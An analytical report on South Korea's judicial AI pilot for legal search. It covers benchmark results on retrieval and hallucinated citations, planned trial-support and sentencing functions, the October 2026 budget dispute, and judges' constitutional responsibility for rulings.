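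In the test, the software receives one case and has to find similar ones. In the broad version, a result counts as correct if it involves the same type of offence. The strict version, which uses about 170,000 cases, also requires similar details, such as the seriousness of the harm, the relationship between defendant and victim, and whether the judge accepted a claim of self-defence. Five legal experts helped define these details, and OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the cases.

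The researchers also built a new search method, which gave the paper its name. Their model reads a case and writes out the legal elements that a similar judgment should contain, such as "distributed the images for profit". The software lets it write only strings of words that occur in the collection, so each string leads back to a real judgment. The researchers trained the model to begin with legally meaningful words, because if it begins with a date or a town, it can continue only with words that follow that date or town in some judgment, and the search goes off course.

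The scores give the share of the first five results that were correct:

| Search method | Broad test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| LegalSearchLM | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| SAILER (legal embedding model) | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| BM25 (keyword search) | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Contriever (general embedding model) | 0.48 | 0.01 |

On the broad test, the new method found about 3.4 correct cases in its first five results, compared with about 2.6 for keyword search. This test is less relevant to a court because its labels come from the charge and the provision in each judgment, and a court that records both could filter by them. On the strict test, which is closer to what a judge wants, the new method did only slightly better than keyword search, and about two-thirds of the results were wrong with either method. The general embedding model was close to useless, which fits the researchers' explanation that a single vector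 loses the details of a long text.

No method was best for every offence. For traffic offences, SAILER scored 0.94 on the broad test and LegalSearchLM only 0.47.

These scores don't apply directly to the pilot. The test covers only criminal cases and uses whole cases as queries, whereas a judge types a short question. Some results that the strict labels mark as wrong might still be useful to a judge. It is unknown whether the courts use LegalSearchLM or anything like it. Still, given these scores, it is unsurprising that judges have complained about irrelevant precedents from the pilot.

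Another study, *KoBLEX*, tests the answers as well as the search, using questions that take several steps of reasoning and may need more than one provision. Keyword search finds candidate provisions, a re-ranking model trained on Korean data reorders them, and one of three language models writes the answer. The test scores the provisions and the answer separately, which is useful because a bad search and a misread passage need different fixes.

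Answer quality also depends on which collection the system searches. *LRAGE* (2025) gave a small Llama model five documents for each question about Korean legal knowledge. The model consistently did better with documents from KoPS, a legal collection, than with pages from Korean Wikipedia. This result supports the NCA's decision to build a large legal collection, and is directly relevant if the pilot uses Llama K.

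The strongest recent result is a perfect score on the multiple-choice questions of South Korea's 15th bar exam. In July 2026 the legal technology company Jurisupport announced that generative AI combined with its legal research tools had answered all 150 correctly, according to 이데일리's *쥬리서포트 리걸테크 AI, 변호사시험 선택형 150문항서 '만점'* (2026). So Korean law itself is no longer too hard for these systems. But unlike an exam question, a judge's question doesn't state the relevant facts or come with a short list of answers that includes the right one, and the precedent it needs may not be in the collection.

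### Which parts of the design are public

Chang reported on the contract that Konan Technology's contribution includes its search technology, so the company's later project for the Ministry of Government Legislation offers a clue to how the courts' system might work. For that project, Kim reported, Konan plans a vector database of about 7.6 million laws and regulations, divided down to individual items within a clause. The ministry's system will rephrase users' questions in legal terms and account for which laws rank above others. But Konan signed the ministry contract almost four months after the courts' pilot opened, and it may have changed its methods in between.

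| Part of the system | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Types of document | Published | Choi; The Korea Times |
| Identifying the legal issues in a question, then searching | Published in outline | Choi |
| Providing precedents or statutes with the answer | Published | Choi |
| Several language models, some trained for law | Published as part of the winning bid | Chang |
| Cutting documents into passages | Inferred, very likely | Standard practice; Konan's ministry project |
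| Vector search | Inferred, likely | The court's contrast with simple keyword search; Konan's ministry project |
| Combining vector and keyword search | Inferred, likely | Standard practice |
| Re-ranking | Inferred, less certain | Common practice |
| How the software attaches citations | Unknown | |
| Labels for overruled rulings and old versions of statutes | Unknown | |

The unknown parts of the system matter more to a judge than the inferred ones. A missing warning that a precedent has been overruled could decide an appeal, while the use of vectors would make little difference to a judge who reads the sources anyway.

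### Does the pilot already use generative AI?

Reports disagree on whether the system uses generative AI. In February, Choi wrote that it does. In June, The Korea Herald reported that the judiciary had completed the first of four stages and was "also pushing to introduce generative AI into the system". In November, one person quoted in 이데일리 compared the pilot unfavourably with generative AI and likened it to a web portal's search engine, as if the pilot were not itself generative AI.

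The pilot could in principle show summaries without generating any text. Supreme Court precedents often come with an official summary of the holding, so a program could find the right precedent and display its summary. This would fit the June report and the comparison with a portal.

This explanation fits the Supreme Court's own statements less well. The court warned that some answers may contain inaccuracies, which would be an odd warning if the answers were official summaries copied word for word. It also said that the system does not rely on commercial large language models, which it would have little reason to mention if the system used no language model at all. In its strategy report, the NCA had promised natural-language questions and answers, similar to the generative services on the market.

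The June wording probably refers to later functions, such as summarising case records. The same article says the NCA had secured money "to introduce its own internal AI system" when the pilot had already been running for four months, so "introduce" there seems to mean expanding an existing system. The speaker in November may have meant services like ChatGPT, which many people call "generative AI".

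The pilot therefore very likely (perhaps 85%) already uses a language model to write its answers. The NCA could settle the question by naming the model. If the pilot only searches for documents and displays them, it can't invent a precedent, and its bad answers come from the search or from mistakes in the documents.

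## How accurate is it, and do judges use it?

Most of the public evidence about judges' experience of the pilot comes from one newspaper report. On 23 November 2026, nine months after the launch, 이데일리 quoted a civil judge at the Seoul Central District Court, surnamed Kim. The judge said some associate judges were trying to use the system, but it often gave irrelevant results and was good for reference at most. Another person said it looked especially dim compared with generative AI, and likened it to another search engine on the level of Naver (a Korean web portal) or Google. The headline described judges as turning away from the system.

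Two comments can't show how common the problem is among 3,150 judges. Judge Kim was also partly describing what colleagues do, and the press is more likely to report complaints than successful searches. But the complaint is specific, and nine months is long enough for first-week problems to have passed. It also fits the research on Korean case search, where about two-thirds of the top results failed the strict test of similarity. So the pilot probably returns irrelevant precedents fairly often, though it's unclear whether that means one question in ten or one in two.

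Associate judges usually do much of a panel's research and drafting, so they have the most to gain from a good search tool. If they have tried this one and treat it as background reference, that is a worse sign than a lack of interest among presiding judges. The remark doesn't cover judges who sit alone, who hear most first-instance cases.

Comparing the system with general AI services is only partly fair. A general service can give a fluent answer based on an invented precedent, and that answer can look better than a clumsy list of real precedents until someone checks it. But those services also run stronger models than the courts can install, and a judge who has used one will expect the same quality from the courts' system.

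### Explanations for the bad results

In an interview published the same day, an expert told 이데일리 that accuracy matters most in legal AI because cases decide people's property and liberty. The expert therefore called for a real-time data connection to keep statutes and precedents current, which is harder on a closed network.

However, out-of-date material would lead to missing or superseded rulings, not the irrelevant ones Judge Kim described, which come from the search itself. The closed network also shouldn't make it much harder to keep precedents current, since the courts write them and already hold them electronically. Statutes come from outside, but staff could import the official text every night. If the collection is out of date, slow updating is a likelier cause than the network.

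Chung Tae-ho's point about how well the judiciary has organised its records fits the complaint better. He told The Korea Times that both the volume and the quality of the data matter. The courts clearly have the volume, but the quality is harder to judge from outside. If nobody has labelled judgments by legal issue, for example, the software has to infer from the wording which of two deposit cases is about repairs.

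### What the courts have published

The NCA does not appear to have published any accuracy figure, test set or user survey for the pilot by early December 2026. The Korea Times reported that the pilot was under evaluation and that the courts planned to make the first phase more accurate, so the NCA may well have internal results. In October, 최 reported the figures that the NCA and the Sentencing Commission gave the lawmaker Kim Dong-a. These cover contracts, spending and the number of documents to process, but not accuracy or use.

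In October, the Supreme Court surveyed civil, family and administrative judges about false citations, and 81% had come across AI-invented precedents in their cases (김주영, 2026, *판사 81% "AI가 만든 '가짜 판례' 경험"*). The finding is about other people's use of AI, not the pilot. The survey took eleven days and the results came out 17 days later, so a similar survey about the pilot would be quick to run. The NCA may be waiting for its evaluation to finish.

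Usage figures should be even easier to produce, because the system runs on the courts' own network and software of this kind normally logs each question. The share of users who come back after a month and the share of answers whose sources they open would be more informative than the number of people who have logged in, which counts a judge who gave up after one try the same as a daily user.

### What tests of similar systems have found

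Without results for the pilot, the best available guide is the limited research on other legal AI. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) reviews the evidence and notes that evaluations appear slowly while the tools change fast, and that each evaluation covers particular tools on a particular task at one point in time. The error rates below therefore measure different things, and none can substitute for the pilot's own.

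A newer model does not necessarily produce fewer hallucinated citations. *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of such citations did not consistently fall. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best mid-2024 release of GPT-4o. Stronger models now exist, but a court that replaces an ageing model would still have to measure the effect on citations.

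*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, August 2026) is the most detailed recent study of systems that search first and then answer with a language model. The researchers tested eight systems, combining two search methods (keyword search and an embedding model) with four language models. They used 317 questions about the European Union's data protection regulation (GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code. They split every answer into separate factual claims and counted a claim as a hallucination if the evidence contradicted it or didn't support it.

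The table shows the lowest and highest rates of flawed answers for each body of law:

| System | Law | Claims per answer | Claims hallucinated | Answers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search + GPT-5 | Civil code | 7.5 | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| Keyword search + Llama (8B) | Civil code | 6.1 | 17.9% | 45.8% |
| Keyword search + GPT-5 | GDPR | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| Embedding search + Llama (8B) | GDPR | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% |

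Most flawed answers contained a single bad claim. They are better than answers that are wrong throughout, but one bad sentence among 17 good ones is harder to spot.

A legal expert then wrote 142 new questions, and some of the results changed a lot. GPT-5 with keyword search had been the best system on the civil code, but its share of flawed answers rose from 8.3% to 33.8%, level with one of the Llama systems. GPT-4 with embedding search did best on the new questions, with flawed answers 4.2% of the time on the GDPR and 8.5% on the civil code. Das and colleagues conclude that the main trends held up, and GPT-based systems did still do better overall. But a court that chose its system using the first set of questions would not have chosen the best one for the second.

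Many of the new questions contained a false premise. One such question, from the original set, was how the GDPR requires companies to file their assessments in a public register, although it has no such requirement. GPT-5 with keyword search gave flawed answers to 30.8% of the false-premise questions about the GDPR, about twice its rate for general research questions. This matters in court because each party frames the law in its own favour. If a judge copies one party's misstatement of a rule into a question, the answer may rely on it.

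The exact percentages deserve some caution. The researchers also give a stricter rate, which counts only claims that the evidence contradicts. It should never be higher than the broader rate, but for GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code it is 16.6%, twice the broader rate, probably because the two measures compare the claims with different texts. The researchers also did not test newer models, and their Llama model is a small general one, whereas KT trained Llama K further on legal data. If the pilot resembles these systems, somewhere between a tenth and a half of its answers contain something its sources don't support, a range too wide to be of much use to a judge.

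Citation-checking software, recommended in 이데일리's interview, would help but is not yet reliable enough to replace the judge's own check. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested five models on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted errors. GPT-5, working as an agent that could take several steps, caught 84.4% of the errors. However, its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that were correct, was only 55.0%. These figures imply that about 41% of its warnings were correct. It also needed an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, and all the models struggled with subtle errors. A checker inside the courts could be better at confirming whether a ruling exists, because it could look up the case number directly.

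**Korean judicial tasks.** The public test closest to the courts' plans is *TriBench-Ko* (2026), by researchers at Seoul National University and KT. It tests models on summarising rulings, picking out relevant precedents, identifying legal issues and linking evidence to claims, four tasks based partly on the Supreme Court's planning report. Thirteen models answered 1,414 yes-or-no items, many containing a planted error, and three lawyers reviewed every item. Scores run from 0 to 1 and give equal weight to "yes" and "no" items. On an evenly split set, a model that always gave the same answer would score about 0.33.

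Picking precedents was the hardest task, with an average score of 0.534. The models were especially bad at noticing that an important precedent was missing, and the average fell to 0.293 when that was the planted error. The test gives each model a list of candidate cases, so any search mistakes in a real system would add to these errors.

KT's Mi:dm 2.0 came fourth overall with 0.728. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 led with 0.835, and Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that the courts could also install on their own machines, came third. Mi:dm had the best score for omissions, but it was only 0.614. A small Llama model scored 0.386 overall, not much better than giving the same answer every time. KT has an interest in the results, but the researchers have released the data and code, and KT's model did not come first. The version they tested may not be the one in the pilot.

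Omissions are a particular problem for summaries because a judge who reads only the summary may have no sign that anything is missing. One item used a Supreme Court ruling that a mortgage contract was void because a party lacked the capacity to make decisions. Qwen3.5-9B approved a summary that gave the right outcome but left out the evidence on capacity and the Supreme Court's rebuttal of the lower court.

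**Answers from memory.** A study from Japan, which like South Korea is a civil-law country, shows why the search step matters. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) checked every statute and precedent that language models mentioned in written exam answers. The models invented or misstated 66.9% of the precedents but only 14.8% of the statutes. Including the relevant laws in the prompt consistently lowered the error rate. Precedents probably cause more errors because there are far more of them and each appears less often in the training text.

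The most widely cited figures come from a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who tested commercial research tools that search before they answer. According to *Commit or Abstain?*, the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, even though vendors had marketed some of them as hallucination-free. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) describes these errors as fabricated citations, but the researchers also counted wrong answers and real sources that didn't support the text. The figures show that searching first doesn't eliminate hallucinations, but they don't describe the tools on sale in December 2026.

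### What a fair test would measure

The pilot's suppliers have presumably tested it, but a supplier's claims are a poor substitute for an independent test. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) makes this argument about commercial tools for surveying statutes. Vendors of these tools promise weeks of research in minutes but give few technical details. Asking judges whether they like the answers isn't enough to measure reliability either. In one study that *From Process to Evidence* reviews, law professors generally preferred AI answers about contract law to other professors' answers. The review considers this design suitable for education but not for measuring reliability.

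*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) offers a better standard. It argues that a real citation doesn't make a legal claim reliable. By its standard, a test of the courts' system would measure whether the cited authority supports the particular claim, whether it applies in the right jurisdiction, whether it applies at the right date, and whether the answer left out other relevant authorities.

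- **Is the right precedent among the first results?** This needs a list of correct answers for each question. The courts could build one from past judgments, much as *UK-PRBENCH* does with British cases: take the legal question a judge faced, remove that judgment from the collection, and see whether the system finds the precedent the judge cited. Lawyers would have to review the misses, because another ruling may be just as good.
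- **Does each citation exist?** Software can compare case numbers with a register, but the register has to be complete. If a system cites 100 real rulings and the register lacks eight of them, the test will report an 8% hallucination rate when the true rate is zero. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* takes its title from this problem. The NCA holds the courts' own records, so it could run this check better than any outsider.
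- **Does the citation support the sentence?** Someone has to read both to catch a mismatch like the one between unpaid rent and repair costs in the deposit example.
- **Is it still good law?** The tester has to know which rulings the Supreme Court has overruled and which version of a statute applied on the relevant date.

The right precedent also depends on the type of case. A former chief judge told the Asia Business Daily in 2024 that judges in civil cases look for similar legal principles, while in criminal cases they look at the sentences in similar cases. A system could do well on one type of case and badly on the other, which a single average would hide.

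The margin of error also depends on the number of questions. If the system gets 90% of 50 questions right, the margin is about eight percentage points. With 200 questions, it falls to about four. Writing 200 questions with expert answers would be a modest expense for a 14.5 billion won project. The questions should come from judges' real work, with confidential details removed, because exam questions are much tidier than the ones judges face. Some should include false premises.

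The Supreme Court's stated aim for the system, Choi reported, was to help judges and staff find and review legal material more quickly, so accuracy alone wouldn't show whether it meets that aim. To test this, the NCA could randomly assign judges to use either the pilot or the existing keyword search and give both groups the same questions. It could then time them and have lawyers grade the results without knowing which group produced them.

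### What the errors cost in checking time

Suppose an answer has five citations, each is right with probability 0.9, and the errors are independent. The chance that all five are right is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

So about 41% of answers would contain at least one bad citation, even if 90% of all citations are good. For 95% of answers to have no bad citations, about 99% of citations would have to be good. The 90% figure is not especially pessimistic, because a citation has to exist, support the sentence and still be good law. If citations pass each of these checks 97% of the time, again independently, only about 91% pass all three.

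Treating errors as independent is a simplification, but it may not be far off for good systems. The figures from Das and colleagues allow a rough check. GPT-5 with keyword search averaged 17.9 claims per answer on the GDPR, and 1.5% of its claims were hallucinated. If those errors were independent, about 24% of answers would contain at least one, and the actual figure was 20%. For the small Llama model with keyword search on the civil code, the same calculation gives 70%, but the actual figure was 46%, so its errors clustered in certain answers.

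How a judge should check an answer depends on whether its errors cluster. If they do, one bad citation is a good reason to distrust the whole answer. If errors are independent, the judge has to check every citation, because four good ones are no evidence about the fifth.

The time this takes can be estimated with made-up but plausible numbers. Say a judge needs 40 minutes to research a question by hand. Checking one of the system's citations takes four minutes, and replacing a bad one takes another 15. With *p* as the probability that a citation is right, the expected time in minutes is

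$$T = 5 \times 4 + 5(1-p) \times 15$$

At *p* = 0.9 this comes to 27.5 minutes, a saving of almost a third. At *p* = 0.6 it comes to 50 minutes, which is longer than the judge would have taken without the system. The break-even point is about *p* = 0.73. A judge who has had several bad answers in a row could reasonably conclude that the system's *p* is lower than that and stop using it.

How long checking takes also depends on the design. Confirming that a ruling does not exist can be slow. One judge quoted in *AI 'ghost cases' haunt South Korean courtrooms* complained about the time it takes to check the cases lawyers cite, since a wrong number may just be a typo. If the pilot links each citation to a document in its own store, the judge can skip that step and go straight to checking whether the ruling supports the answer.

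If research takes a fifth of judges' time, the saving at *p* = 0.9 would let them handle just under 7% more cases, down from the earlier estimate of 11%.

This also doesn't account for the precedents the system fails to find, which judges can't discover by checking the listed citations. A judge who repeated the whole search by hand would take 67.5 minutes on a question that would otherwise take 40. Judges can skip the manual search only if they know how often the system misses something important, so the most useful figure the NCA could publish is probably how often the right precedent appears in the first few results.

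## What is to be added by the end of the project, and is it on schedule?

Legal search is the first of four phases in a 45-month project. Financial News reported in March 2026 that KT and its partners have to meet 128 requirements in 12 areas over that time. Most of the remaining functions would read the case record, which the pilot doesn't do.

In the same article, KT was more definite than the Supreme Court, saying that the search service combines a vector database with retrieval-augmented generation. Unless KT meant a later version, this confirms that the pilot uses vector search and makes it almost certain that a language model writes its answers.

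### The four phases

The NCA does not appear to have published a timetable that assigns every function to a phase, but the second phase is reasonably clear. Choi reported that a court official at the launch named case overviews and analysis of key issues as planned additions, and The Korea Times describes the second phase in much the same way.

The dates have to be worked out. Nine months passed between the first contract in July 2025 and the second-year contract in April 2026, which leaves exactly three years of the 45 months. The later phases therefore probably run from one April to the next:

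| Phase | Likely dates | Functions | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | July 2025 to April 2026 | Legal search with summarised answers | In pilot since February 2026 |
| 2 | April 2026 to April 2027 | Summaries of complaints, briefs and responses; disputed issues | Under contract, no announced release |
| 3 and 4 | April 2027 to April 2029 | Checks on draft judgments; addresses for service | Still to come |

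It is unclear which phase will bring the checklists for new cases, the "law clerk" function, speech to text or the settlement forecasts.

On these dates, the project would finish a few months after the NCA's original target of 2028. A 45-month project ending in December 2028 would have had to start in April 2025, when the NCA was still briefing companies. So the project probably started about three months late and has not made up the time, which is a short delay for a public computer project.

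### What the later functions would do

Most of these functions come from the Asia Business Daily's summary of the NCA's strategy report. The table starts with those furthest from the judge's own decision.

| Function | What goes in | What comes out | How close to the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding addresses | The case record | A person's address and contact details | Far |
| Speech to text | Sound from the hearing | Live subtitles and a transcript | Far, unless the transcript is wrong |
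| Checks on drafts | The judge's draft | Formal errors, logical slips, awkward phrasing | Follows the decision |
| New-case checklist | A complaint or indictment | The claims or charges, the law that applied at the time, points to check | Shapes the preparation |
| Case summary | Complaints, briefs and responses | Each side's main points | Fairly close |
| Disputed issues | The same filings | The points on which the parties disagree | Close |
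| "Law clerk" | Trial materials and related law | A review memo | Very close |
| Settlement forecast (optional) | Filings and similar cases | The chance of a settlement, possible terms, amounts in similar cases | Very close |

Finding addresses matters because a civil suit normally can't go forward until the court has served the complaint on the defendant. A landlord who has moved can hold up a tenant's claim for weeks, even when the new address is already in the case file. Of all the planned functions, this one may offer the most benefit for the least risk. The main risk is that a letter goes to someone else with the same name.

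For speech to text, the project plan includes more than 400 hours of courtroom recordings and transcripts, according to 최, presumably to train or test the software. MLex's *AI may be used to support trial sentencing, South Korea panel advises* (2025) reported that the judiciary's AI committee has also recommended customised tools, such as speech to text, for socially vulnerable groups. Subtitles could help a litigant who is hard of hearing follow the case. A missing "not" in a witness's answer is a bigger problem in the transcript than in the subtitles, because the trial judge heard the witness and may notice the error, but an appeal judge reviewing the facts may only read the transcript.

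Checks on a draft carry little risk as long as the judge has already decided the case. Suppose the judge finds 3 million won of damage to a flat in the reasons, but deducts 5 million from the deposit in the order. A warning about the mismatch could prevent an appeal, though the judge still has to work out which number is wrong.

Accounts differ on whether the software will also write parts of the judgment. The Korea Times mentions only checks on drafts, but KT's announcements include help with drafting judgments. Chang and the Asia Business Daily both listed this among the contracted functions in July 2025, and KT repeated it in March 2026. "Help" could mean filling in the parties' names and the history of the case, which would mostly save typing. It could also mean proposing the reasons for the decision, which the judge would then edit instead of writing. The strategy report suggests more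 limited help, since it presents drafting mainly as a task that legal search would support.

The checklist function would extract the claims or charges from a new filing and connect them with the relevant law. At that stage the court has only one side's account, so a good checklist would do more than repeat it. If a tenant sues a landlord, for example, it would prompt the judge to ask whether the landlord has a counterclaim. In criminal cases, the function would also list orders the court may have to make besides the sentence.

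The strategy report also mentions generating correction orders, which tell a litigant to fix a defective filing. A court can reject a complaint if the plaintiff doesn't comply. Someone without a lawyer could lose a good deal of time because of a mistaken order.

Judges seem to need the summaries and lists of disputed issues most, given how many of them named long case files as their main burden. These functions can also affect the result of a case. Suppose a landlord wants to deduct 3 million won for a damaged floor, and the tenant answers that the marks are ordinary wear. If the software lists the disputed issue as "the cost of the repairs", it leaves out the tenant's main defence. Every sentence in the summary could still be true, so the judge would notice the omission only by going back to the tenant's brief, which is the reading the summary was supposed to save.

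Many of the 8.38 million documents in KT's database are probably scans or PDFs with images. The files take up about 25 terabytes, or roughly 3 megabytes each, while the plain text of a 30-page brief would take up well under a tenth of 3 megabytes. The software has to convert scans and images into text before it can summarize them, and a misread digit in a bank statement would carry over into the summary.

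The **"law clerk"** function would look for legal issues in the trial materials, gather related sources and write a review memo. The Asia Business Daily compares it to an AI agent, meaning software that carries out several steps on its own. The newspaper's English report calls the function "Roclock", which is the Korean pronunciation of "law clerk" spelled in English letters.

Korean courts already employ people who write such memos, so judges are used to starting from someone else's analysis. But the steps depend on each other. If the software misses the question of ordinary wear, it won't search for precedents about it, and the memo won't show that anything is missing. The models tested in *TriBench-Ko* were bad at identifying a missing precedent even when they were given a list of candidates.

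**Settlement forecasts.** Before the first hearing of a civil or family case, the software would estimate the chance of a settlement, suggest terms, and show the amounts courts had awarded in similar cases. The strategy report marks this function as optional, and Financial News did not mention it among the services KT described in March 2026, so the NCA may have dropped it.

That might be for the best. Judgments only cover disputes that did not settle, which may differ from the rest. For example, if landlords with weak cases tend to settle early, the judgments will make landlords look more successful than they are. The forecast could also influence a later ruling, because in Korea the judge who tries to settle a case may go on to decide it. A judge who has seen that similar tenants recovered 70% of their claims may find it hard to forget that number.

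None of the published functions would decide a case. Lee Ho-sun, a law professor at Kookmin University, told The Korea Times that judges' workloads would fall if AI could deliver conclusions in summary cases, but the NCA has announced nothing close to that.

### The separate AI for sentencing

An amendment to the Court Organization Act created the Sentencing Commission in April 2007, according to the commission's history. The commission writes guidelines that recommend ranges of punishment. Judges may depart from them but must give reasons. The *2025 sentencing guidelines* (2025) cover 48 groups of offences, from murder to violations of the animal protection law. The commission's chairperson, Lee Dong-won, wrote in *Chairperson's Greetings* that it wants the public to trust the courts regardless of which judge hears a case.

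In August 2025 the judiciary's AI committee recommended introducing AI gradually to support criminal trials and sentencing. MLex reported two conditions: someone must verify that the technology is fair and reliable, and judges must make the final review. The commission's project got its first budget the following year.

To decide how long a fraudster should spend in prison, a judge needs a representative set of similar cases, because no single case settles the question, and "similar" depends on many details. By contrast, one Supreme Court ruling can settle a point of law, such as whether a tenant has to move out first, and 50 more rulings that agree add little. *A Foundational Study on Developing a Structural Model for AI-based Sentencing Prediciton* (Park, Cho and colleagues, 2024) says sentences are hard to predict because courts apply many aggravating and mitigating factors and because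 the result often rests on the judge's own assessment. The study analysed 50 judgments in violent-crime cases to work out how software could extract the details that matter, including the reasons for the sentence.

In a made-up example, ten defendants each defrauded someone of about 50 million won. The five who repaid everything got eight months on average, and the five who repaid nothing got 18. A judge is now sentencing someone who repaid everything. If the software overlooks repayment, it will show an average of 13 months, five more than the average for defendants who repaid. Matching cases on more details fixes this but leaves fewer cases to compare. If the judge also wants only first offenders with a single elderly victim, there may be one case left, or none.

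Past sentences also don't show what judges should have decided. In *Term of Penalty Prediction using ChatGPT*, Cho and Han suggest that AI could reduce the differences in punishment caused by judges' personal leanings and biases. Their program searched for precedents with similar facts and had ChatGPT predict the sentence. It reached a weighted F1 score of 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as an older kind of language model trained specifically for the task.

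Current models would probably do better, but their accuracy would still be limited. If two judges would give different sentences on the same facts, no program can predict both from the facts alone. A program that was also given the judge's name could score higher by learning the disparities the commission wants to remove. Prediction accuracy is therefore a poor measure of success for this project.

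A better measure might be whether sentences in similar cases move closer together once judges use the tool, though judges could converge on a punishment that is too harsh. This measure also needs a baseline. Korea's sentencing guidelines list factors for each kind of offence instead of using a fixed grid, so judges keep a lot of discretion. The American law professor Brandon Garrett argued in The Lawtimes (2022) that Korea should collect data on how consistently judges apply the guidelines. Gathering that data first would cost little compared with building the system.

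### The budget dispute of October 2026

On 12 October 2026 Kim Dong-a, a lawmaker of the ruling Democratic Party who sits on the National Assembly's Legislation and Judiciary Committee, released the two projects' spending records. The NCA and the Sentencing Commission had supplied the figures, so they are probably reliable, although the ruling party was in conflict with the judiciary at the time. 최 reported these amounts, in billions of won:

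| Budget | Amount | Spent |
|---|---|---|
| Trial support, 2025 | 4.706 | 0.577 in 2025, 3.895 in the first half of 2026 |
| Trial support, 2026 | 4.239 | Nothing by September |
| Sentencing support, 2026 | 6.578 | Nothing by September |
| Both projects, 2027 | 6.796 requested | |

Kim Dong-a said he sympathised with using AI to reduce trial delays, but called it a typical waste of the budget to leave money unspent and then ask for billions more. He also objected to the NCA's handling of privacy.

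The zero for trial support is much less alarming than it sounds, because the courts paid for the project in 2026 with money from the 2025 budget. Korea's budget year ends in December, and a public body can carry over money it has already committed under a contract. Clients also commonly pay for much of a software project only after inspecting the work.

Suppose a court signs a contract for 4 billion won in July, pays 500 million in advance, receives the software in February and pays the other 3.5 billion in the spring. The first year's accounts will show that the court spent an eighth of its budget, even though nothing went wrong. If it signs the next contract in April and again pays on delivery, the second year's budget can stay unspent until winter.

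The actual figures fit this pattern. The NCA signed the contract in July 2025, spent 12.3% of that year's budget by December, opened the pilot in February and had paid out most of the rest by the end of June. In total it spent 4.472 billion won, or 31% of the contract's value. By the end of September 2026, a little over 14 of the project's 45 months had passed, or about 32%. By this rough measure, spending on trial support was almost exactly on schedule.

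The measure is limited because some of the money may have gone to costs outside the contract, and a payment shows that the NCA accepted the work, not that judges find it useful. Neither spending figure includes another 234 million won, about 5% of the 2025 budget. That money may have lapsed, or the work may have cost less than planned.

Kim Dong-a's criticism is much stronger for the sentencing project. The commission had not chosen a contractor by October, contrary to its original plan, so it had no unfinished work awaiting payment. Money not committed to a contract is harder to carry over, and even a company chosen in October could have completed little by December. The project's budget for the year was also more than 1.5 times that of trial support. If both projects kept all their 2026 money and also got what they asked for, they would have 17.6 billion won to spend in 2027, more than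 the entire four-year contract for trial support.

The courts' record with other purchases gives lawmakers some reason for suspicion. The NCA had already lost a security budget of 1 billion won by ordering too late. But leaving money unspent until the software works is better than buying equipment to use up a budget. In August 2026, state auditors found that the Supreme Court had increased its computer orders for that purpose and had stockpiled more than 6,000 PCs and 3,000 printers, according to Financial News' *Supreme Court Justices Received Monthly Incentive Payments of 2 Million Won* (2026).

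Kim Dong-a said he would press the NCA on its spending plans at the parliamentary audit that month. Korean media do not appear to have reported the NCA's answer. A useful answer would have covered when the NCA expected to inspect the second year's work and how much it would then owe.

### What the second-year contract has delivered

The NCA does not appear to have announced any result of the April 2026 contract by early December. The Korea Herald reported in June that the judiciary had completed the first of the four stages. However, the search system was still officially a pilot at the end of September, and judges were still complaining about its results in November.

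The first phase took almost seven months from contract to pilot. At that pace, case summaries would have reached judges in November 2026. The Korea Times had reported that the courts were aiming to develop the second phase as early as that year. A delay would not be surprising, because court files are longer and messier than search queries. If the contract year runs to April 2027, the consortium still has several months left.

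The trial-support project is probably a few months behind the NCA's original plan but not clearly behind its contract, while the sentencing project is late by any standard. There is perhaps a 65% chance that case summaries will be piloted by the end of June 2027. The estimate would be higher if the NCA had shown the summary function to judges or given a date for it. It would be lower if the consortium has to spend much of the second year repairing the search, since the "law clerk" function in particular would have to rely on it to find precedents.

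## Who answers for a ruling when a judge has used the system?

Users must make the final check that the Supreme Court left to them at the launch, Choi reported. This adds little to a judge's formal duties, because a judge who signs a ruling already answers for everything in it. Seo Yoon Lee, a judge at the Supreme Court's training institute, told a New York State Bar Association seminar, "Every judgment comes with a judge's name on it" (Melnitsky, 2026, *AI Creates Challenges for Judges and Courts Around the World*).

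The person who uses the system and the judge who signs the ruling are often different people. Court staff can use the pilot too. On a three-judge panel, an associate judge might ask it about repair costs, work the answer into a draft and pass the draft to two colleagues who never see the precedents behind it. All three sign the ruling, though only the associate judge was in a position to check the answer. Something similar has happened in the United States. According to PYMNTS, two federal judges acknowledged in 2025 that staff had used AI tools to help draft orders that contained errors.

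### What the constitution requires

Article 27 of South Korea's constitution gives citizens the right to a trial under the law by qualified judges. Article 103 requires judges to rule independently, according to their conscience and in conformity with the constitution and statutes.

Neither article bars judges from using help. Judges have long relied on commentaries, research staff and colleagues' memos, and a search tool that lists precedents is not very different. A program that decided a lawsuit alone would clearly breach Article 27. The case is harder when a judge signs the system's conclusion without working through it. Formally, a judge has ruled, and the judgment would not show that the conclusion came from the system.

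Article 103 raises a problem that checking citations doesn't solve. It protects judges from pressure inside the judiciary as well as from the government, and the NCA, which runs the system, also handles judges' personnel matters. If the developers ranked Supreme Court precedents first in every answer, trial judges would see fewer of the lower court rulings that took another view, even though they are usually free to agree with those rulings. Ranking documents isn't the same as telling a judge how to rule, and every library catalogue has some order, but a single ranking could shape the research of 3,150 judges at once. Publishing how the system ranks documents would largely answer this objection.

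### The rules judges have been given

A study group of judges wrote the first rules. Its guidelines, published in March 2025, cover the basics of AI, principles for developing and adopting it, and cautions for judges who use it or hear cases involving it, according to MLex's *Guidelines on using AI in courts adopted in South Korea* (2025). They describe AI as a good way to make courts more efficient and accessible, but only one means of serving the judiciary's core values. A study group has no power over other judges, so the guidelines are presumably advice.

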